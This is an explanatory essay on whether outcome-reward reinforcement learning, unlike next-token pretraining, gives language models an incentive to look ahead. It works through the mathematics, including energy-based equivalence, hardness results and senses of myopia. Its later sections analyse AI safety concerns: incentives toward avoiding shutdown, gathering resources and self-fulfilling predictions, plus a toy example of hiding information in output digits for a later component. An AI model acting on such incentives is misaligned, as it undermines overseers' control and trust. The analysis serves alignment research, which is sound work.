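# Next-token likelihood, sequence-level reward and the incentive to look ahead

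## Next-token training, outcome reward and the claim that they differ on lookahead

A language model is a neural network that gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in a text. Tokens are words, pieces of words or single characters. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process is called autoregressive because each new token depends on all the earlier ones, including those the model produced.

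Developers train such a model in stages. In pretraining, they run it over a very large body of existing text and adjust its parameters so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. This produces a base model, which does little except continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Later stages turn the base model into an assistant or a problem-solver. Many of them use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a whole answer, a program or a second model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

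The short description of the two procedures leaves out details that determine whether pretraining teaches a model only to guess the next token while reward for a finished answer teaches it to look ahead.

### Next-token likelihood and teacher forcing

Write a text as a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

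p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

This is an identity and involves no approximation. It is also only one way to divide up the same joint probability, as *Thinking into the Future* (2026) points out; one could equally go from right to left. Pretraining takes the left-to-right version and minimizes the negative sum of the logarithms:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The loss terms are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11, which add up to 2.41. Most of the loss comes from the middle token, so training mainly pushes the model to raise that token's probability.

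Each term uses the true prefix. Even if the model put most of its probability on a wrong second token, the third prediction would still start from the second token of the actual text. This is teacher forcing, which Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, trace to Williams and Zipser in 1989. They say it is popular because errors do not accumulate during training and the hardware can process all positions at once. The parallel computation also needs a causal mask, which stops each position from reading later tokens, as *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) explains. When the trained model generates text, it has only its own tokens to build on, and researchers call this mismatch with training exposure bias.

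### Outcome reward and the policy gradient

An outcome reward is a single score for a whole generated sequence. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model lists the primes, adds them step by step and puts its final answer in a box. A short program extracts the number, compares it with 77 and returns 1 or 0. The program doesn't check the steps, so an answer with two addition mistakes that cancel out would still score 1. For a coding problem, the program runs the model's code against known cases, such as whether the tenth Fibonacci number comes out as 55. Where no program can check the answer, developers often use a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of answers.

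Each complete sequence that the model generates from its own earlier tokens is a rollout. Training aims to raise the expected reward over rollouts,

J = E[R(y)], with y drawn from the model,

and the obstacle is that the checking program has no slope. One cannot ask it in which direction to nudge the parameters. The policy gradient avoids the problem by differentiating the probability of each rollout and leaving the reward alone. The gradient of J is the sum, over all possible rollouts, of R(y) times the gradient of p(y). Since the gradient of p(y) equals p(y) times the gradient of log p(y), that sum is an average over the model's own samples. And log p(y) splits into token terms, which gives

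∇J = E[ Σₜ R(y) · ∇log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

Each ∇log p is the direction in parameter space that makes one sampled token more likely. The reward multiplies each of these gradients, so in the prime-number example, the first word of the answer gets the same multiplier as the boxed 77.

This estimate is very noisy with few rollouts, so practitioners subtract a baseline from the reward. This doesn't change the expected gradient as long as the baseline does not depend on the token in question. A common choice is to sample several answers to the same prompt and use their average reward. If one of four answers is correct, the average is 0.25, so every token of the correct answer gets a multiplier of 0.75 and every token of the three wrong ones gets −0.25. A variant leaves each answer out of its own average, which gives 1 and −⅓, the same multipliers scaled by 4/3. Some algorithms, such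 as Proximal Policy Optimization, train a second network to estimate the expected reward from each point in the answer, which lets them give different multipliers to tokens in the same answer.

The last component is the KL penalty. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and subtract a penalty from the reward, weighted by a number β, for how far the new model's distribution has moved from the copy's. This is meant to stop the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. Theoretical accounts rely heavily on this term, but developers use it less and less. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent work without it, and Lambert reports that many training programs for reasoning models switch it off entirely.

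### Why "token-level versus sequence-level" is not the difference

Writers often describe the contrast as one of scale. Lambert calls instruction tuning, which uses the next-token loss on example answers, "a per-token update", and says that reinforcement learning from human feedback works on the level of the response. That is accurate about where the score attaches. It does not explain why one method would favor lookahead, because the logarithm of the chain rule is

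log p(x₁, …, x_T) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The left side is the log-likelihood of the whole sequence, and the right side is the next-token loss with its sign reversed. In the three-token example, 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 is 0.09, and the negative logarithm of 0.09 is again 2.41. Training on every next token is therefore the same as training on whole texts, and a model that got every next-token probability exactly right would also get the distribution over whole texts right. The policy gradient is considered the sequence-level method, but it is also a sum over tokens.

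*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewrites next-token training as a reinforcement learning problem with a horizon of one step, where each position is an episode one token long. The model draws a token, and if it matches the text, the reward is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it. Otherwise the reward is 0. If the true token has probability 0.2, the model draws it one time in five and receives a reward of 5, so the average policy-gradient update is exactly the ordinary gradient of the token's log-probability.

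With an outcome reward of 1 or 0, no baseline and no KL penalty, wrong rollouts contribute nothing to the gradient, and correct ones contribute the gradient of their log-likelihood. The update is therefore next-token training on the model's own correct answers. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) proves a result of this type for a controlled task in which a model must output the product of a string of +1s and −1s. The model first learns from a mixture of short answers and long worked ones, and is then trained again on its own successful answers. In the first round of this second stage, with high probability, the objective equals next-token loss on the same two kinds of string, but in different proportions from the original mixture.

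### What does differ

In pretraining, the model predicts each token from a prefix that someone else wrote, whereas in reinforcement learning the prefix includes text the model has just written, including any false starts.

The two objectives also have different optima. Next-token likelihood is highest when the model reproduces the distribution of the training text, including its mistakes. For reward with a KL penalty, Lambert shows that the optimal model gives each answer its probability under the frozen copy, multiplied by exp(R/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If β is 0.1 and the copy solves a problem 1% of the time, the probability of each correct answer rises by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, relative to every wrong one, and the optimal model solves the problem 99.6% of the time. The proportions among the correct answers do not change.

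The remaining difference is how each objective assigns credit to tokens. In pretraining, the score for token t is that token's log-probability, which doesn't depend on later text. With outcome reward, the multiplier on token t depends on everything that comes after it, because the reward arrives only at the end. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares learning from outcome reward to learning chess by playing without a coach, where the player finds out who won but not which moves decided the game.

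These differences do not always occur together in current practice. In on-policy distillation, a student model generates its own rollouts, and a stronger teacher model scores every token by the probability the teacher assigns it.

| Method | Whose prefixes | Scores | Does a token's score depend on later tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on existing text | the text's | one per token | no |
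| On-policy distillation, as Thinking Machines Lab runs it | the model's own | one per token | no |
| Outcome reward | the model's own | one per rollout | yes |

In the lab's own example, the student gets a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treats the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalizes the tokens that begin the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from what the student had already written. An outcome reward would depend on that final answer and, without a second network to assign credit to individual tokens, would penalize every token in the rollout equally.

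The lab also tried crediting tokens for the teacher's later scores, found no improvement, and left that credit out. The method still works well. In figures that the lab takes from the Qwen3 technical report, a model that began at 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems reached 67.6% through reinforcement learning and 74.4% through on-policy distillation, which took about a tenth of the computing time. Long-range credit may still be useful, since the teachers in such pipelines have often been through reinforcement learning themselves and may pass on what they got from it. But a gain after training on a model's own rollouts is weak evidence about outcome reward in particular, because distillation can also produce one. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers use the technique, so comparisons of models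 before and after post-training often include the effects of more than one training method.

### The argument in premises

A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*, contains a compact version of the argument: reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, so it strengthens patterns of reasoning that are good at achieving outcomes. Spelled out, and with the contrast to pretraining added, it goes like this:

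1. Next-token training scores each position only on the probability of the true next token, with the true prefix supplied.
2. Computation about tokens further on therefore lowers the loss only where it improves the prediction of that one token.
3. Outcome reward multiplies the update for every sampled token by a score that depends on the rest of the rollout.
4. A model that works out where a token leads before emitting it will collect more reward, so the updates strengthen that computation.
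5. Outcome reward therefore creates an incentive to look ahead that next-token training lacks, and models trained with it will look ahead more.

Premises 1 and 3 describe the algorithms. Most of the argument's problems are in premise 2, because the terms of the loss share parameters and intermediate results, so work done at one position can lower the loss at another. Premise 4 holds only if looking ahead increases the reward on the task and the model already succeeds sometimes. If all four rollouts in a group fail, their average reward is 0, every multiplier is 0, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The conclusion adds a prediction about trained models to a claim about incentives, but a model may never learn to exploit an incentive present in its training.

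One objection in the same LessWrong discussion is that reinforcement learning need not reward only outcomes, since a designer could write a reward based on both the result and the means. That is correct, so the argument applies only to rewards based on the result alone. Thankaraj and colleagues discuss a criticism that offers separate support for the argument. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can hide the need to plan, because the true prefix already reveals part of the answer. If so, next-token training may fail to produce even the lookahead that would lower its own loss.

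### Three kinds of lookahead

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "myopic" to mean several things. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post with a human author's ideas and mostly GPT-4's wording, distinguishes three of these meanings.

A model may anticipate later tokens in order to predict the present one. In a transcript of a chess game between strong players, for example, the next move depends on replies several moves deep, so a model that works out those replies will predict the move better. The loss on that single move is enough to encourage this lookahead, and premise 2 allows for it.

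A model may also store information for later positions. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, a mechanism called attention lets later positions use intermediate results from earlier ones. During training, the gradient of a later token's loss flows back through attention and adjusts the earlier computation. After "The Eiffel Tower", a model might retrieve the tower's location even though the next token is very probably "is". Retrieving the location does little for the current prediction but may help a great deal ten tokens later. In this case, premise 2 fails if "only" covers the whole loss.

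Alternatively, a model may choose a token for the effects it will have. Under teacher forcing, the model's output never becomes part of the prefix for later predictions, so pretraining on existing text is what the post calls "consequence-blind".

A comment under the post separates storing from choosing with an example in which the data are triplets (x, z₁, z₂). One component, f, processes x; a second predicts z₁ from the result; a third predicts z₂ from the same result and the true z₁. Training adjusts f on both losses. If f is small, it may lose some accuracy on z₁ to gain more on z₂, which is storing. Other commenters observe that this tradeoff would disappear with unlimited capacity. Now suppose that z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0, and is hard to predict when z₁ is 1. A system that chose its outputs for their consequences would predict 0 for z₁ too often, to make z₂ easier to predict. Training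 doesn't encourage this, because the third component gets the true z₁ whatever the second one predicted.

Each kind needs its own test. To test for anticipation, a researcher can look inside the model for a representation of a later word, alter it, and see whether the present token changes. To test for storage, a researcher can block the gradient from later losses to earlier computation, retrain, and measure how much worse the model predicts. Neither result would show that a model picks tokens for their effects. Testing for that requires varying a token's consequences while holding fixed its likelihood under the training text. For example, in chess games between beginners, a model with good next-token predictions should give a typical blunder a high probability, even if it internally represents the move as losing. Training the same model on a reward for winning should lower that probability.

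## What an optimal next-token predictor has to compute

Suppose a text so far reads "She works as", and the next words will be an article and then a noun, which is "engineer" with probability 0.5, "doctor" with probability 0.3 and "artist" with probability 0.2. "Engineer" and "artist" both take "an", so the correct probability of "an" is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the probability of "a" is 0.3. A model that gives "an" a probability of only 0.6 has an average loss of 0.632 on the article, compared with 0.611 for a correct model. It has this extra loss on the article regardless of what it then predicts for the noun.

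The same holds for any token y after any prefix s:

p(y | s) = Σ_z p(y, z | s)

Here z ranges over every possible continuation of the text after y, so a correct next-token probability is a sum over all those continuations. Premise 2 requires lookahead to improve the present prediction. This restriction is weaker than it sounds, because the present prediction depends on every later word that constrains it.

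The identity gives the probability but doesn't specify how a model computes it. A table of counts could record that "an" follows "She works as" in 70% of cases without representing any noun. But counting fails for prefixes that never occurred in the training text, and nearly every long prefix is new. If the previous page describes the woman's bridge designs, "engineer" becomes more likely, so the probability of "an" has to rise too. A network that gets this right across many unfamiliar pages probably has some internal estimate of the profession, but we can't infer that from the 0.7 alone.

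### From whole-sequence scores to next-token scores

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, approach the same sum from the other end. They begin with a function R that reads a prompt x and a complete response y and returns one number. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total gives a probability for each response:

p(y | x) = exp R(x, y) / Σ_y′ exp R(x, y′)

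Researchers call this an energy-based model, with −R as the energy. It accounts for the whole sequence, since R is computed from all of it. It is very hard to use directly because the denominator has one term for every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of ten tokens, that is about 10⁴⁷ terms.

An ordinary language model has local scores instead, called logits. After prefix s, it gives each possible next token y a logit q(s, y), then exponentiates and normalizes over the vocabulary only. Blondel and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, prove that every set of whole-sequence scores has an exact equivalent in logits:

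q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s with y added)

V(s) = log Σ_y exp q(s, y)

r(s, y) is the part of the whole-sequence score that token y contributes immediately. V is the soft value of a prefix, which is the log of the sum of the exponentiated scores of all its continuations. If y ends the sequence, there are no continuations to value, so q equals r. This form also covers a score given only at the end, where r is 0 for every token except the last.

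Suppose the phrases "an engineer", "a doctor" and "an artist" have whole-sequence scores of log 5, log 3 and log 2. Calculating backward from the nouns gives a soft value of log(5 + 2) = log 7 after "an" and log 3 after "a". The articles have no score of their own, so these soft values are their logits. Normalizing gives 7/10 and 3/10, the same probabilities as before. The soft value before the article is log 10, the log of the denominator in the whole-sequence formula.

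The score the prefix has already accumulated multiplies every option for the next token by the same factor, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized. As Blondel and colleagues point out, the next-token distribution depends only on each candidate token's immediate score and on what could follow it. A model still has to read the prefix, but only to work out those two things.

The recursion computes the soft value of a prefix from the soft values of all its one-token extensions, which require those of all their extensions, and no two of these branches ever merge. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a maximum length of T, converting whole-sequence scores into logits therefore takes on the order of V^T steps. The reverse conversion takes only about V × T steps for a given response. The difference arises because each token in a language model can depend on the whole prefix. If the next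 token depended only on the previous one, all prefixes with the same last token would share one soft value, and converting scores into logits would take about T × V² steps.

### The soft Bellman equation

The Bellman equation, a standard equation in reinforcement learning, has this form. It expresses the value of a situation in terms of the reward for the next action and the value of the situation that follows. Here the situation is the prefix and the action is the next token. Adding a given token to a given prefix always produces the same new prefix. Blondel and colleagues show that their recursion is a special case of the soft Bellman equation, which describes the best policy for an agent that earns reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. The soft version replaces the ordinary equation's maximum over actions with the log of summed exponentials. For two options worth 2 and 1,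 the maximum is 2 and the soft value is 2.31.

Text generation with a length limit never returns to an earlier prefix, so the soft Bellman equation has a unique solution, which can be computed exactly in a single pass backward from complete sequences. In general, solving the equation takes repeated approximation and a discount on distant rewards.

Dai, Xie and Hovy (2018), in *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization*, had already derived the recursion for training sequence models on measures such as translation quality. They wanted a target for each token that would reproduce a given target distribution over whole sentences. They proved that the recursion is the only solution once the value of ending a sentence is fixed. Their version includes a temperature τ, which makes the soft value τ log Σ exp(Q/τ), where Q plays the role of q. As τ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary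 maximum, and a token is worth what its best continuation is worth. At τ = 1, the number of continuations also matters. A prefix with ten continuations that each score 0 has a soft value of log 10, or 2.30, which is higher than the soft value of 2 for a prefix with a single continuation that scores 2.

In pretraining, the whole-sequence score that best fits a body of text is the log-probability of each text, up to a constant. If the whole score arrives at the end of the text, the soft value of a prefix is the log-probability that a text begins with that prefix, up to the same constant. It reflects no preference about how the text ends, so a typical beginner's blunder in chess has a high soft value. The recursion therefore describes anticipating later tokens to predict the current one. It describes choosing tokens for their effects only when the scores measure something like success.

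Pretraining can train a model toward a sum over exponentially many futures without computing that sum, because each training text is one sample of how its prefix can continue. If 70 of 100 texts continue "She works as" with "an", the average next-token loss over all 100 is lowest when the model gives "an" a probability of 0.7, and this requires no list of professions or sum of their probabilities.

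### Equal minima

Blondel and colleagues compare training a whole-sequence scorer to maximize the likelihood of complete responses with training a next-token predictor by teacher forcing. For any data distribution, the two losses have the same minimum, and the recursion turns an optimal set of scores into an optimal set of logits. Teacher forcing therefore loses nothing at the optimum by scoring one token at a time. In reply to Bachmann and Nagarajan's criticism of teacher forcing, Blondel and colleagues argue that the objective is sound and that any failure to plan must come from the difficulty of reaching the minimum. Experiments are needed to determine whether training reaches it.

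The theorem holds in what Blondel and colleagues call function space, where the logit for every token after every prefix can be set independently. A real network has to produce all those logits from a limited set of parameters. They acknowledge that a whole-sequence scorer may read a response in both directions, while a next-token predictor can use only the tokens so far. The predictor has to compute the immediate score and also, from the prefix alone, a summary of every possible continuation. They leave open which of the two functions is harder to learn.

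Errors in the logits have a bounded effect on the distribution over responses. Let ε be the largest difference between the model's logits and the exact logits q\*, over all tokens and prefixes. For responses of up to T tokens, the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the target is then at most 2Tε. Logit errors of up to ε can also shift the log of the normalizing sum by up to ε, so each token's log-probability is off by at most 2ε, and these errors add up over the T tokens. For a response of 1,000 tokens and logit errors of 0.01, the bound is 20.

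That number is much too pessimistic for small errors. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result on bounded random variables, gives at most ε²/2 per position, or 0.05 for the whole response. The stricter requirement is that ε must cover every prefix, including ones that never occur in training. Blondel and colleagues cite a theorem that some transformer can achieve any ε above zero, provided its internal vectors grow with the vocabulary, but training may not find suitable parameters.

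Their experiment used models small enough to calculate everything exactly. One setting had eight tokens and sequences of length four (4,096 possible sequences), and the other had four tokens and sequences of length eight (65,536). They chose a probability for every sequence and trained pairs of transformers with roughly 3,600 or 77,000 parameters. One model in each pair scored whole sequences and the other predicted next tokens. Both reached the same loss, and their loss curves stayed close throughout training. After conversion through the recursion, the whole-sequence scorer's logits also matched the next-token model's, except when nearly all the probability was on one sequence, where only the distributions matched.

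This is good evidence that the algebra works in trained networks and that, at this scale, the next-token model is no harder to optimize. It is weak evidence about lookahead in language, because the models trained on the exact loss over all possible sequences, so they never had to handle an unfamiliar prefix, and the data contained no problem whose answer required working out. A lay summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, written for the machine learning conference ICML, describes a chatbot that predicts the next word perfectly as "inherently acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". That is a fair description of the optimum, as long as it isn't read as a claim that the model actually plans.

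### One choice under several targets

Next-token likelihood and outcome reward share the mathematics described so far, but they have different target distributions over sequences. A small example shows how much this difference matters.

Suppose a base model opens its answer to a problem with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. Answers that open with A succeed 10% of the time, and answers that open with B succeed 50% of the time. Out of 1,000 samples, 600 open with A, of which 60 succeed, and 400 open with B, of which 200 succeed.

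More next-token training on all 1,000 samples leaves the optimal probability of B at 0.4. This is true even if the network contains perfect estimates of both success rates, because those estimates don't help predict which opening comes next.

Now give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a KL penalty of weight β, so that the optimum again multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(R/β). As Blondel and colleagues put it, this optimum is itself an energy-based model, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is an attempt to fit a next-token model to it. Adding up the answers behind each opening gives the weights

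A: 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(1/β))

B: 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × e^(1/β))

With β = 1, the weights are 0.703 and 0.744, so B's probability is 0.51. The logs of the two brackets are the soft values of the openings relative to the base model, 0.16 for A and 0.62 for B. Lowering β to 0.25 raises B's probability to 0.74. As β approaches zero, only successful answers contribute to the weights, the ratio of the weights approaches 0.06 to 0.20, and B's probability approaches 0.77.

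The last case needs no reinforcement learning. Suppose we discard the 740 failures and run ordinary next-token training on the 260 successes. Since 200 of the successes open with B, the optimal probability of B is 200/260, or 0.77 again.

| Training target | Optimal probability of B | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of all samples | 0.40 | 26% |
| Reward, KL weight 1 | 0.51 | 49% |
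| Reward, KL weight 0.25 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Reward, KL weight approaching 0 | 0.77 | approaching 100% |
| Likelihood of successful samples | 0.77 | 100% |

In the last row, the loss on the opening still doesn't depend on how the answer ends. The ending affects which answers the filter keeps before training, and by Bayes' rule this weights each opening by its success rate. The shift toward more successful openings therefore comes from the change of target, not the form of the objective. This counts against the strong version of the argument, in which next-token training doesn't favor openings that lead to success because it scores tokens one at a time. It supports a weaker version, in which next-token training gives no reason to prefer B if nobody has selected the text for success.

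The value of 0.77 also depends on the KL penalty. Suppose there is no penalty and training can set every later token freely. Some answers that open with A succeed, so a model that always gives one of those earns a reward of 1. A model that always opens with B and continues successfully also earns 1, as does any mixture of the two, so the reward alone doesn't favor either opening. Even a tiny penalty breaks the tie, because it preserves the base model's proportions among successful answers.

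The result is different if the model can't control later events, for instance because a dice roll decides whether the answer succeeds. The success rates then stay at 10% and 50%, and without a penalty the only optimal policy is to always open with B. Repeated filtering would approach that policy, because each round multiplies the odds of B by five. Its probability would rise from 0.40 to 0.77, then 0.94, then 0.99. The value of a first token therefore depends on what the model can do afterward.

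### When the sum is too hard to compute

The A/B example gave both success rates, but in general each rate is itself a sum over possible futures. Computing that sum may be impractical even when the model can compute next-token probabilities quickly. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) uses the example of the probability that a text of length T ends in the word "love". Computing it exactly means summing over roughly V^T texts, where V is the vocabulary size. The calculation would be easy if every token were independent of the others, but such a model would be useless for language.

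*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) shows that finding the exact total probability of all texts that meet a condition is #P-hard, even for a condition as simple as a fixed ending at a fixed length. #P is the class of problems of counting solutions, and computer scientists believe that its hardest members have no efficient algorithm. Efficient exact methods exist when each token depends only on the one before it. In the general case, sampling often gives a usable estimate. If 1% of texts end in "love", about 100 of 10,000 samples will too, which is enough to estimate the probability to within roughly a tenth of its value. But sampling is impractical for an event with a probability of one in a trillion.

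In these results, next-token probabilities are easy to compute until a condition is added. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) shows that they can be hard to compute even without a condition, for a distribution where checking whether a given text belongs to it is quick.

Their texts consist of a logical formula followed by values that make it true. One formula in the paper has four variables, each of which is 1 (true) or 0 (false):

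(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄)

The string 1101 is a valid continuation, because A₁ = 1 makes both brackets true. Checking this takes one pass through the formula. All valid continuations of a formula are equally likely, so the probability that the first digit is 1 equals the share of valid continuations that begin with 1. If A₁ is 1, the other three variables can be anything, which gives eight continuations. If A₁ is 0, A₄ must be 0 and three combinations of A₂ and A₃ work, which gives three more. The correct probability that the first digit is 1 is therefore 8/11, or about 0.73.

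Listing all the cases works for four variables, but no known method is practical for every formula with hundreds. Even telling whether the probability of a 1 is above zero can be as hard as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula has a solution. To prove this, Lin and colleagues turn any formula F into a slightly larger one that always has a solution beginning with 0 and has one beginning with 1 if and only if F has a solution. One such formula accepts either all zeros or a 1 followed by a solution of F. A fast and correct next-token predictor could then quickly determine whether F has a solution by predicting the first digit.

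Satisfiability is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Lin and colleagues assume that no such method exists, even for programs that come with a reasonable number of parameters prepared in advance with unlimited effort. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but researchers widely believe it. It makes the result apply to trained networks, because more data or longer training cannot help if no suitable parameters exist. The number of parameters would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. For some distributions, no efficient model can even approximate all the next-token probabilities to within a constant factor, however large, including when the model can use random numbers and every string has nonzero probability.

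The equal-minima theorem guarantees that the right logits exist, but Lin and colleagues show that for some distributions no network of practical size can produce them. How much this matters for ordinary text is less clear. The proof concerns the hardest formulas as formula length grows, and Lin and colleagues leave open whether most kinds of text that are easy to check have the same problem.

The objection doesn't favor outcome reward, because a model trained on reward also has limited computation for each token. The two objectives can still require different computations. For the formula above, maximizing likelihood requires the proportion 8/11, which the model has to get by counting solutions. If any valid answer is rewarded and there is no KL penalty, the model can get full reward by always opening with 1, since every continuation then works. Finding one solution is still hard in general,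 but counting them all is believed to be harder. Adding a KL penalty makes the proportions matter again, so the model again has to count solutions.

Lin and colleagues also describe ways around the limit. A large enough lookup table can store any next-token probabilities, but its size grows exponentially with the length of the text. A more practical option is to let the model write a hidden string before the visible one. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of continuing "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". To do this, a model has to factor the number, which is presumably infeasible for large enough numbers. A program that writes the whole sentence can choose the primes first, multiply them and then print the result. A language model can do the same if it first writes the primes in hidden text. Hidden text helps less when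 the user supplies the number, because the model then has to factor it.

A model can also use more computation on each token. The network in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) attends to several hypothetical continuations of the text before it predicts the next token, which is a rough version of the sum over futures. On several tasks it outperformed ordinary transformers with more parameters. According to the paper, some of the benefit may come from the extra computation rather than the content of the continuations.

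Cao and Vempala also prove that if a model's next-token loss cannot fall much further at a slightly larger size, no test of limited size can distinguish its continuations from real ones by more than a chosen margin. Each test takes a prefix and the next k tokens and returns yes or no, such as a check that a short derivation is correct. If a test could distinguish the two kinds of continuation, one could use it to build a slightly larger model with lower loss by reducing the probability of the blocks of k tokens that the test flags. This requires a sum over all possible blocks. The tests do not have to be used in training.

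The theorem covers recurrent networks, which process a text step by step with a fixed-size memory, and it assumes that training finds the lowest loss available at each size. The required number of units grows only polynomially with k and doesn't depend on the length of the document. But the bound on running time grows exponentially with k, so the theorem doesn't contradict the hardness results. A network with that much time could try every answer to a short problem. There are 1,024 possible answers with ten binary digits and about 10³⁰ with a hundred digits.

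## Whether training credits a token for what it brings about

A system scored on its predictions can raise its score by predicting better or by changing what it predicts to make it more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can learn what readers like, or it can drive away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. A language model would be doing the latter if it chose a token because the text that follows it is easy to predict.

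*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formally defines this kind of incentive. It draws a decision problem as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can influence its score through that variable. The test for a reader's opinions supposes that the reader sees the usual post but holds the opinions that a different post would have produced. If the expected number of clicks changes, the system can use opinions to get clicks. The incentive is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the score. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes self-fulfilling prophecies as a path of this type, from a system's answer through the state of the world to its reward.

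Pretraining on existing text can't credit a model's output for its effect on later tokens, because those tokens are already written and teacher forcing takes each prefix from the text rather than from the model's output.

### Three senses of short-sightedness

*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a July 2023 post by janus, uses "cognitive myopia" for not anticipating later text, "value myopia" for counting only the accuracy of the next prediction, and "consequence-blindness" for ignoring the effects of one's own output. According to the post, pretraining encourages only consequence-blindness.

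The post discusses consequence-blindness because it bears on safety. A consequence-blind system has no reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown as a means to another goal. It could still do these things, either because it imitates people who do them or because training happened to make them goals in themselves.

People who use "myopic" in different senses can easily talk past each other. In late 2022, Murphy and Megan published an experiment on myopia on the AI Alignment Forum, and a commenter objected that GPT-3 was obviously not myopic. When asked to name a fierce orange predator from India, GPT-3 preferred the article "a", as "tiger" requires. For a clever orange ape from Indonesia, it split about 55 to 45 between "a" and "an", and the commenter found that many writers do put "a" before "orangutan". The two prompts differ in more than the animal, so ordinary word statistics may explain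 part of the difference in results. Murphy replied that inferring the animal still helps the model predict the article. By the experimenters' definition, a non-myopic model would predict the article less well in order to predict the noun better.

That definition still covers both storing information for the noun and choosing the article for the text it leads to.

### The toy model with and without the true prefix

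The toy model with triplets (x, z₁, z₂), which Caspar Oesterheld described in a comment under the janus post, keeps these cases apart. Its shared component f feeds two predictors, g₁ for z₁ and g₂ for z₂, and g₂ also receives the true z₁. To put numbers on it, suppose z₁ is 0 in half of the data, and z₂ is then always 0. In the other half z₁ is 1, and z₂ is 0 or 1 according to a rule about x that the model can't compute, so g₂ has to guess. If g₁ gives z₁ = 0 a probability of q, the average loss is

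−½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q) + ½ ln 2

The last term, the loss on z₂, doesn't depend on q. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the easy case more likely, but it increases the loss on z₁ from 0.69 to 1.20 and doesn't lower the loss on z₂, which stays at 0.35.

Now let the model generate both values, and give it a reward of 1 if its z₂ is correct for that x and for the z₁ it generated. It is always right after z₁ = 0 and right half the time after z₁ = 1, so the expected reward is

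q + ½(1 − q) = (1 + q)/2

The expected reward rises from 0.75 at q = 0.5 to 1 at q = 1. With 0.75 as the baseline, every rollout that begins with 0 gets a multiplier of 0.25. Those that begin with 1 get 0.25 or −0.75, an average of −0.25. The policy gradient therefore keeps moving probability toward the first token 0, even though half of the original data begins with 1.

Between these calculations, the model began to build on its own output, and the later score began to adjust the earlier choice. Oesterheld's second example shows why both changes matter. Let x be 10, z₁ the tenth Fibonacci number (55) and z₂ the eleventh (89). Suppose g₁ can compute Fibonacci numbers and g₂ can only add. Then g₁ could output 55.0000000000034, with the ninth number, 34, hidden in the decimals, and g₂ could add 55 and 34. Under teacher forcing, the extra digits don't help g₂, because it receives a plain 55.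 If g₂ receives g₁'s output instead, the digits can help it, but only the loss on z₁ adjusts g₁, and that loss penalizes them. Both losses adjust f, however, so training would then push f to make g₁ produce something useful to g₂, unless the developers block that gradient.

Outcome reward on rollouts meets both conditions. On-policy distillation meets only the first if it gives each token only its own score from the teacher.

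Scoring several tokens together is not enough to credit a token for what it brings about. In *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, a dialogue between LessWrong users habryka and dxu, habryka calls pretrained models "1-token reasoners" and suggests that training on the joint log-probability of two tokens would create a 2-token reasoner. On existing text, though, the chain rule makes that joint log-probability the sum of two ordinary next-token terms, so this would be the same as ordinary pretraining. Habryka also suggests having the model write a whole sentence from its own tokens and penalizing it for differences from the real sentence, which does change the incentive.

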